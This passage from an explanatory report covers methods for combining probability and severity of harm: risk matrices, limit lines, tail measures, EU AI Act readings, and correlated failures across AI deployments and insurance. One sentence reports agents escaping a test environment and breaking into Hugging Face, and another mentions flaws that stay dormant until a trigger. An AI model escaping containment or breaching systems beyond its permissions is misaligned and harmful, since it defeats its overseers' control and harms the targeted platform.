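The proof depends on a negative correlation between frequency and severity. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, quotes a passage from the paper in which Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive, but adds that negative correlation may be common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation because people work hardest to prevent the most harmful events, which makes them rare. A and B fit this pattern.

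A negative correlation makes the reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a larger matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, yet all the infections rated medium had a higher calculated risk than those rated low. The researchers produced a reversal only by fitting a curve to the data and generating extra points from it. Two of these points, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a real virus with a fitted risk of 10 was rated low. The severity scores, which ranged from 10 to 100,000, were the researchers' own judgements. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Their matrix also gave the same colour, green, to risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

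Better colouring can help only to a limited extent. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post by Eight to Late, explains why red and green cells can't share an edge if a matrix is to meet even a very modest requirement, that every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green one. Points with equal risk n lie on the curve frequency = n/severity, which slopes downwards. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge would cross it. Some green points would then lie above the curve and some red points below it, which means those green points would have a higher risk than those red ones.

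Cox adds two more requirements. A small increase in frequency and severity should not move a hazard straight from green to red, and red and green should be assigned consistently to equal risks. Only one colouring of a 3×3 matrix then meets all the requirements, with green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow in the other three cells. On scales with equal steps from 0 to 1, A's 10% and B's one in a million both fall in the bottom row, so both systems have to be green. The designer has to colour that row green however severe the harm, because it includes probabilities all the way down to zero.

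Bands that increase by factors of ten would separate the two probabilities and put A and B on the same diagonal, but each cell would still cover up to a hundredfold range of risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that ordinal scales, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, are also too coarse for an analyst to detect or correct for a correlation between the factors.

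Where severity levels can only be ranked, Srivastava would estimate the probability that a system causes harm of a given level or worse, rather than code the levels as numbers and average them. Estimating this probability for every size of loss produces an exceedance curve.

### Exceedance curves and limit lines

An exceedance curve shows how often an analyst expects losses above each size. Kaplan and Garrick construct one by sorting their list of scenarios by severity and adding up the likelihoods, starting with the most severe. A and B have only one accident each, so each curve is a single flat step. A's curve stays at 0.1 up to ten deaths and B's stays at 0.000001 up to a million, after which each drops to zero.

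The area under an exceedance curve is the expected loss, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for A and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 for B. The curve also shows which probabilities and severities produce that expected loss. It is the most useful of these summaries when people disagree about how to combine probability and severity, because they can all apply their own rules to the same curve.

Regulators often judge such a curve by drawing a limit line that it must stay below:

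highest tolerable yearly chance of x or more deaths = C / x^α

On a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, this is a straight line with a slope of −α and a height set by the constant C. With a slope of −1, multiplying the deaths by ten divides the tolerable chance by ten. If C is 1, the line allows a 10% chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million, so A and B both just touch it.

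With a slope of −2, multiplying the deaths by ten divides the tolerable chance by 100. The line passes through A when C = 10. At a million deaths, the tolerable chance on that line is 10⁻¹¹ a year, and B's chance is 100,000 times that. The weighted loss with α = 2 gave the same ratio.

Both slopes have been used in policy. The Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous chemicals has a slope of −2. It allows accidents with at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years, and with at least 100 deaths once in ten million years. Extended to a million deaths, it would put A over the limit by a factor of 10,000 and B by a factor of a billion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), instead uses a single point, a one-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. A line with a slope of −1 through that point puts both A and B over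 the limit by a factor of 100.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) criticises limit lines because a system fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, however far below the line the rest of the curve lies. A system whose curve follows the C = 1 line exactly from one death to a million passes, although its expected loss is over 14 deaths a year. If A's accident probability rose from 10% to 11%, A would fail with an expected loss of only 1.1 deaths a year. A limit line therefore works better as a warning about particular sizes of accident than as a way to rank systems.

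### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks often summarise possible losses by looking only at the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest loss that the actual loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall at the same level, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. For A and B, in deaths per year:

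| Level | Value at risk, A | Value at risk, B | Expected shortfall, A | Expected shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99.99999% | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

B looks perfectly safe by value at risk until the level exceeds 99.9999%. The measure is unaffected by the size of losses beyond the chosen level, so B could kill a billion people instead of a million without changing the first three rows. Expected shortfall does include those losses. The worst 5% of cases account for all of B's one expected death a year, so its expected shortfall at the 95% level is 1/0.05 = 20 deaths a year.

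The ranking depends on the level as well as the measure. At 80%, both systems have an expected shortfall of five deaths, so they are tied again. An analyst who is free to choose among these measures and levels can therefore rank either system above the other or call them equal.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists both measures among the ways to summarise a probability distribution of consequences, but finds little research on which measures suit the most advanced AI systems. It also warns that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. This applies strongly to B. If its accident probability were ten in a million instead of one in a million, its expected shortfall at the 99% level would be 1,000 deaths, not 100.

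### What "combination" means in the EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a "combination" of a harm's probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. The European Parliament's negotiating text, as Digital Policy Alert reproduces it, also defined "significant risk", based on severity, probability, and the intensity and duration of the effects. The final Article 3 doesn't include that definition. The choice of rule matters because the Act bans AI systems with unacceptable risks, imposes duties on high-risk ones and leaves minimal-risk ones alone.

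Gasiola and colleagues examine three interpretations of "risk." One is expected risk, the sum of probability times severity over all possible harms. They object that under this interpretation, an extremely severe harm would count as minimal risk if its probability were low enough. A regulator who set the limit at two expected deaths a year would approve B, and would still approve it if its accident killed ten million people and had a one-in-ten-million chance of happening each year.

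Another reading is a balancing analysis, in which the regulator first weighs the expected risk without regulation against the benefits of the system's purpose, and then how far regulation would reduce the risk against the burden on providers, users and regulators. The results for A and B could easily differ. If a cheap sensor would prevent most of A's accidents, requiring one would be easy to justify. Whether to regulate B would depend on how useful it is if only a ban would make it safer.

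On the remaining reading, risks are screened by either severity or probability before the other is considered. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a combination of balancing and a severity-first approach. They cite the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions for medical and security purposes, as evidence of balancing. Their evidence for severity first is the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, which has exceptions but does not depend on calculating how likely harm is. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers only severe potential impacts, and a provider can then argue under Article 6(3) that its particular system poses no significant risk.

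The facial recognition ban is weak evidence for this reading. Scanning the faces of everyone who crosses a square interferes with their privacy every time, so the probability of that harm is close to one and the risk is also high under the expected-risk reading. The procedure for high-risk systems is better evidence, because the provider's argument about a particular system comes after the list.

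The severity-first approach also suits harms that have no common unit of measurement. A and B are easy to compare because both kill people. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission stated in its impact assessment that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts sometimes put a price on them, as when the EU's courts awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. But many of these harms can only be ranked, and multiplying a rank by a probability gives a meaningless number. A regulator who starts with severity needs only a ranking for the first step.

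Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting providers and the organisations that use their systems choose the method invites "risk hacking", in which they pick whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower category. They could define probability per interaction instead of per year. If A handled a million uses a year, for example, its 10% yearly chance of an accident would be about one in ten million per use. They could also take the lower end of an uncertain range. Or they could estimate probability by counting past harms but collect too little data to observe any, which would make both the estimated probability and the estimated risk zero.

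The zero-failure bound removes the last of these incentives, because a provider that collects less data has to accept a higher upper limit. Gasiola and colleagues suggest a more general remedy of requiring estimates under several interpretations. For A and B, this would at least show that the answer depends on the rule. They report that, as of August 2026, the Commission had presented no specific method for calculating risk.

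The *Code of Practice* also lets developers choose the format of their estimates, which may be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form. It is more specific about how to decide which risks are acceptable. Developers must normally set tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", to which they may add estimates of risk, and must leave a safety margin. Capabilities mainly indicate what harm a model could do, so this approach is closer to severity first than to expected loss. The same is true of the thresholds that AI developers have set for themselves.

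### The dismal theorem

All of these rules work on A and B because each has a known probability and a largest possible loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that when a risk has neither, the expected benefit of protecting a little future consumption against catastrophe is infinite under certain assumptions. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

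The argument starts from a standard assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. If a person consumes C, the value of a little more consumption is proportional to C^(−η). With η = 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The average value of an extra dollar over all possible futures is then finite only if each further halving eventually becomes less than a quarter as likely as the one before.

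A bell curve for the logarithm of future consumption meets this condition because its tails fall away very fast. But economists have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Averaging over the possible widths gives Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails. Far out in those tails, each further halving of consumption is nearly as likely as the one before, but it still makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The average value of an extra dollar therefore grows without limit. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

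The infinity comes from epistemic uncertainty about the size of the danger, so it arises even if no one identifies a particular catastrophe. That seems to fit opaque systems well, since their makers have limited data and no theory to rule out the worst outcomes. Weitzman expected analysts to assume some limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, rather than take the infinite value literally. He concluded that in practice their results would depend heavily on that limit.

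Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second assumption implausible because a society with such preferences would give up a large part of its income to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike, which people evidently don't do. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to respond as the evidence came in.

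Nordhaus's objection refutes the claim that the expected loss must be infinite, but most of the practical difficulty remains because a finite average can still depend mainly on outcomes that nobody has observed, as the heavy-tailed examples with a cap of eight billion deaths showed. His point about responding in time is stronger for slow dangers such as climate change than for a fast failure in a tightly coupled system.

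### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Expected loss can lead to strange conclusions even when every number is finite. If an analyst counts future generations, a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of losing 10²⁰ lives has an expected loss of 100,000 lives and far outweighs both A and B. Someone could make almost any project look urgent by linking it to a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if a large enough catastrophe can outweigh any ordinary loss, however small the catastrophe's probability.

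Rejecting such rules also leads to problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2024) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.9% of that. Each further swap also multiplies the reward by ten and slightly lowers the chance of receiving it. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years and about two chances in 10²² of receiving them.

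Each swap seems reasonable, but the final ticket looks like a terrible exchange for a guaranteed year. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are three ways to respond. A person can accept the final ticket, which they call reckless. A person can refuse to swap beyond some point, turning down arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which they call timid. Or a person can hold that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes the ranking hard to use for decisions.

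Capping the severity assigned to a catastrophe, as Nordhaus's objection suggests, is a timid response. An analyst who stopped counting at a million deaths would rate a system that could kill a billion people as no worse than an equally accident-prone one that could kill a million. They would also see no value in a safeguard that reduced the potential death toll from a billion to ten million.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives further reasons to doubt that fanaticism is the worst option. People who reject it may have to let their choices depend on things they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because the value of a gamble then depends on how much value the world already contains. If they avoid this, they can rank two gambles one way while knowing that they would reverse the ranking whatever they learned about those distant facts. These are strong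 objections to a rule that is meant to be perfectly rational, but they are less worrying for a regulator, whose rules only have to work for the cases that come up.

Ignoring probabilities below a certain level, as some people would, makes the result depend on how the analyst divides up the risk. With a cut-off at one in ten million, B counts if the analyst considers a year at a time, but not if they consider a day at a time, because its daily chance of an accident is about three in a billion. A million separate systems could each have a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, right at the cut-off, but together have nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

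B is also very different from the cases in this debate. The Dutch guideline already regulates accidents with a chance of one in ten million a year, and nobody calls that fanatical. Concern about a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths doesn't require a special theory of tiny probabilities. The objection becomes serious when someone multiplies a probability like 10⁻¹⁵ by an enormous stake, but in those cases uncertainty about the probability is usually a more immediate problem than the multiplication.

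### Precaution against ruin

Another approach is to stop calculating when the possible loss is bad enough. The precautionary principle has many versions. The EU law version is fairly mild and, as Gasiola and colleagues describe it, justifies preventive measures based on a risk assessment where the science is uncertain. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter version for ruin, meaning global and irreversible harm. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin because people can't recover and try again.

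Their argument relies on repetition. If a society faces a probability p of ruin every year, its chance of surviving shrinks towards zero, just as a system's chance of avoiding any failure does over many uses. At 1% a year, the chance of ruin within a century is 63%. At one in a million a year, it is 0.01% within a century and takes a million years to reach 63%. Eventual ruin is certain in both cases if nothing changes, but people would have far more time to reduce the smaller risk. The argument is therefore much weaker when the yearly probability is low, and an analyst needs an estimate of p to know how much weight to give it.

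Neither A nor B counts as ruin in this sense, although a million deaths would be terrible. A cruder rule that compares only the worst possible outcomes would rule out B, however unlikely its worst outcome was.

Sunstein, a law professor, makes the best-known objection to strict precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids every serious risk also forbids the precautions against it. Delaying a new drug protects people from its side effects but harms the patients it would have cured. If banning B led people to go back to an older system that killed three people every year, the ban would raise the expected number of deaths from one to three. Some people would accept that increase to remove the chance of a million deaths, but they would have to argue for the ban instead of assuming that it was the safe choice.

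Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, provided that the regulator also considers the cost of the precaution and any catastrophe it might itself cause. An opaque system with the power to do great harm could fall under this principle, but the condition that nobody can assign a probability is demanding. A rough upper bound on the failure rate, combined with a firm limit on what the system can do, may be enough to show that the expected harm is small.

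## Adding up harm across many systems

A developer may sell the same model to thousands of companies, and the total harm in any one year depends on whether their systems fail at the same time. Ten thousand systems that share a flaw can have the same expected loss as ten thousand unrelated systems, but they could cause far greater losses in a bad year.

### Why averages add and spreads do not

If 10,000 companies each have an AI system with a 0.1% chance per year of costing the company $1 million, each company's expected loss is $1,000 a year, and their combined expected loss is $10 million a year. This total doesn't depend on whether the failures are connected, because the average of a total always equals the total of the averages.

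The spread of the total does depend on the connections. Write σ² for the variance of each loss, which measures how widely it varies around its average, and ρ for the correlation between any two losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For n losses:

variance of the total = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each of the n losses contributes σ², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further ρσ². In the example σ is about $31,600. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in dollars and easier to interpret:

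| Correlation ρ | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $3.2 million |
| 0.001 | $10 million | $10.5 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $316 million |

If the failures are independent, the companies lose between $2 million and $20 million in total in 99.8% of years. If all the systems fail together, the companies lose nothing in 99.9% of years and $10 billion in the other 0.1%.

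Even a correlation of 0.001 more than triples the spread, because 10,000 systems form about 50 million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance. For failures this rare, that correlation means that when one company's system fails, any other company's chance of a failure in the same year is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Nobody could detect that difference from a few years of records.

Adding more systems makes the total more predictable only if their failures are close to independent. If failures are independent, increasing the number of companies from 10,000 to a million reduces the standard deviation from 32% of the expected total to 3%. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the expected total, however many companies there are.

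The correlation ρ doesn't determine how bad the worst year could be. A correlation of 0.1 might come from a 0.01% chance that all 10,000 systems fail together, with every other failure independent. It might also come from a 1% chance of a bad year in which each system has a 10% chance of failing, with no failures in other years. The expected total and standard deviation are the same in both cases, but the joint failure costs $10 billion and the bad year costs about $1 billion. Only an exceedance curve or one of the tail measures described earlier would show the difference.

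The expected total stays at $10 million only if each company's loss stays at $1 million. When thousands of companies need the same few specialists at once, repairs take longer, which can make each loss larger. If each company lost $3 million in a joint failure, and all failures were joint, the expected total would be $30 million. Correlation would then raise the expected total as well as the spread.

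### An unknown failure rate that every use shares

Failures can be correlated even if none of them causes another. Suppose the makers of an opaque system think it probably never fails, but see a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 1,000 uses. They should expect an average of one failure per 100,000 uses.

If the makers knew that the failure rate f was exactly 10⁻⁵, they could expect no failures or one, and the chance of eight or more would be 1 in 100,000. In fact there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 100. The uses are independent once the true rate is known, but the makers don't know it, so a failure in one use is strong evidence that others will fail too. The correlation between any two uses equals the variance of the unknown rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. Here the correlation is about 0.001, which raises the standard deviation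 of the number of failures from 1 to 10.

Epistemic uncertainty therefore widens the spread of the total whether or not it changes the average. For the log-uniform range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ discussed earlier, the expected number of failures in a million uses is 109, with a standard deviation of about 206, compared with about 10 if the makers knew the rate.

A shared rate also has an advantage, because testing one copy provides information about all of them. The flawed system would pass 3,000 tests only 5% of the time, so a clean result reduces the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 0.05% and the expected number of failures from 1 to 0.05. A gradual release helps in the same way. If the makers begin with 5,000 uses and the flaw exists, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure before the other 95,000 uses. This only works if somebody notices the failure quickly, and it doesn't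 work for a flaw that stays dormant until a particular date or event triggers it in every copy at once.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment, such as three pumps that a single flood can disable. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for such common-cause failures. It divides the failure probability p of each component into a share β, due to causes that disable every copy, and a share 1 − β, due to causes that affect only one. For n copies:

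P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With three pumps, p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the chance that all fail is about one in 20,000. If the pumps failed independently, it would be one in a billion. A fourth pump would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes. To reduce that risk, engineers have to make the pumps less alike or protect them from the flood.

For rare failures, β is almost equal to ρ. For the 10,000 companies, a β of 0.1 gives the 0.01% chance of losing $10 billion.

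For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from records of how often several copies failed together. No comparable records exist for AI systems, and tests can't confirm independence when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the other arguments for independence are too subjective to substitute for this missing evidence.

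The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every copy or none. A faulty update to an AI model, for example, would affect only the customers who had installed it. More detailed versions, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities to failures of two, three or more copies, but they need even more data.

### Separately written programs that fail together

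Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

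Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. About 20% of individual version failures coincided with a failure of another version. No test came close to making all 27 fail, so a beta-factor model with β at 20% would greatly overstate the chance of a total failure.

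About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

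Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their result might not extend to other programs. Theirs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The experiment was also controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accuse some supporters of the multi-version method of misrepresenting their work. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

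Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

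The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake looks more like a misconception that many models share.

The study also tested majority voting in every group of three programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. That is a useful improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average for groups would have been only about 0.3. More than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. The study used only one specification, which had been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

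### Shared errors among language models

Companies might try to avoid shared failures by buying models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models and mostly with ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities.

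Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead models that have little in common. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjust for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they use the answers of the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong options are. They then score the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than expected and 1 is the maximum.

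The average score was 0.17 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote least alike. The study measured this similarity by how well a program could compress a pair's answers to other prompts together. Errors were still modestly correlated after the adjustment. Choosing models that write differently may help a little, but the study did not test whether doing so would reduce a company's joint failures.

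The adjustment helps explain why models make the same errors, but it can mislead someone adding up harm. If every model gives the same wrong answer because it is plausible, all of their users suffer the consequences, whether or not the models share a flaw.

Shared training data is one likely cause of common errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show how it can make separately trained models fail on the same people. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a certain group, and several developers train on the same sample of 1,000 people, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains nobody from that group. In that case, the models have no evidence about its members and may all misjudge them. Retraining from a different random starting point doesn't solve this, because it corrects only errors that come from chance in the training itself. Reducing the chance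 of missing the group to 1% would take about 4.6 times as much data.

Correlated errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% of people would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The number of rejections was the same in both cases, but being rejected everywhere is probably much worse than being rejected by most firms.

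In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the probability the model gave minus the outcome, 0 or 1. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Some of the models might have seen the outcomes in training, but the average was still 0.78 after the 154 most suspicious questions were removed. By the variance formula, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

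High correlation in this sense doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical. Spiro contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be comparable. The human crowd on the same questions had about half the average squared error of the best model, which suggests that the models shared some avoidable errors. However, people could update their forecasts as events unfolded. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

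More recent models show a similar pattern in finance. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each response due to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. These remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5.

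This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are not 21 separate observations. The situations also differed in recent price movements and analysts' opinions, and two good traders could react to those in the same way, so what remains after removing the response to the gap is not necessarily error.

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets that mixed copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of the market grew. They then gave every copy the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When the models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Whether correlation helped or harmed the market therefore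 depended on whether the shared information was accurate. This comparison covered only three models, which is too few to support the general claim in the paper's title.

### From test errors to harmful failures

None of these correlations can be used directly as ρ in the example with 10,000 companies. All the studies except the market simulation gave every model the same question, but companies mostly give their systems different inputs. A shared weakness causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it in many places at once, such as a faulty update or a false news report that every system reads. Without a common trigger, the companies still share an unknown failure rate, but the failures are spread out over time and people have more chance to respond.

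Harmful failures may also have different causes from exam errors. Models often get exam questions wrong because they lack some piece of knowledge, and models trained on similar text will lack similar knowledge. Whether an agent exceeds its authority probably depends more on later training and on its permissions, which vary between developers and companies. This is a reason to expect harmful failures to be less correlated than exam errors. But many companies use copies of the same model, which are more alike than any two different models.

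Agents can also fail together in a single incident. In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

Rare failures are also much harder to study than exam errors. If two models each do something harmful on one input in a million, both will do so on one in a trillion if their failures are independent, but on about one in ten million if the failures have a correlation of 0.1. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth would take tens of millions of tests on both models and a reliable way to recognise the harm.

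A model used to judge other models can miss the errors it shares with them, which are the ones most likely to occur in several models. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overrates weaker models, partly because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

Separate safeguards reduce the correlation between harms. Suppose the 10,000 systems always fail together, in 1% of years, but each company's own safeguards independently prevent harm nine times out of ten. The correlation between failures is 1, but the correlation between harms is only about 0.1, which still produces a standard deviation of $100 million. The studies don't establish the right value of ρ for harmful failures, but with this many systems, even a value far below those in the studies would make it unsafe to assume independence.

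### Why insurers want to exclude AI

An insurer relies on many policies to even out its losses. If it charged each of the 10,000 companies $2,000 for cover, twice the expected loss, it would collect $20 million a year in premiums. If the systems failed independently, claims would exceed that amount about once in 600 years, usually by a few million dollars. If all the systems failed together, claims would exceed premiums only once in 1,000 years, but the insurer would be short by almost $10 billion.

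In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explained that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but that an error by one AI provider might bring them thousands of linked claims at once, which they could not absorb. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, adds that liability insurers normally assume losses are independent, which is hard to justify when so many businesses depend on a few models.

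Opacity also made insurers wary of AI. An executive at the insurer Mosaic called AI "too much of a black box", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Mosaic covered some software with AI features but declined to insure large language models. An insurer in this position can't confidently estimate the average loss from a policy, and it can't count on other policies to offset an error in that estimate.

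*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's website, describes a recent precedent. Before 2008, insurers covered complex mortgage products that they could not properly assess. They suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis, and governments had to rescue some of them. The article proposes that, instead of excluding AI altogether, insurers require good risk management from their customers, as they already do with cybersecurity.

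Exclusions have since become widely available. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional forms in July 2025 for use from January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a count of 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

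These are filings with regulators, not policies, and they may be weak evidence of what insurers intend to do. AIG said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusions. In October 2026, it told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An expert who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were using them. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described their rollout as limited.

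Brokers, who negotiate for the companies that buy insurance, have resisted AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes, and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Its chief executive, John Doyle, also said that a broad exclusion could create confusion, as Saini reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. The insurers that issued those policies may already have a large correlated exposure that they have not priced.

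Other insurers are choosing to cover AI. In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy additions that explicitly cover it, according to Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026). Cowbell plans to sell a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Munich Re offers cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. Such a limit caps the insurer's loss on each claim, but 1,000 claims at the limit would still cost $50 billion, so an insurer also has to restrict how many of its customers depend on the same model.

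Some insurers have pulled back from covering AI, but this is not evidence that the expected loss is high. An insurer might reject a risk with a modest average loss because the possible losses vary widely, or exclude it from ordinary policies to charge for it separately. Opacity can limit even specialised cover. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, that condition could rule out most large language models.

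## Full risk models for advanced AI and what they have found

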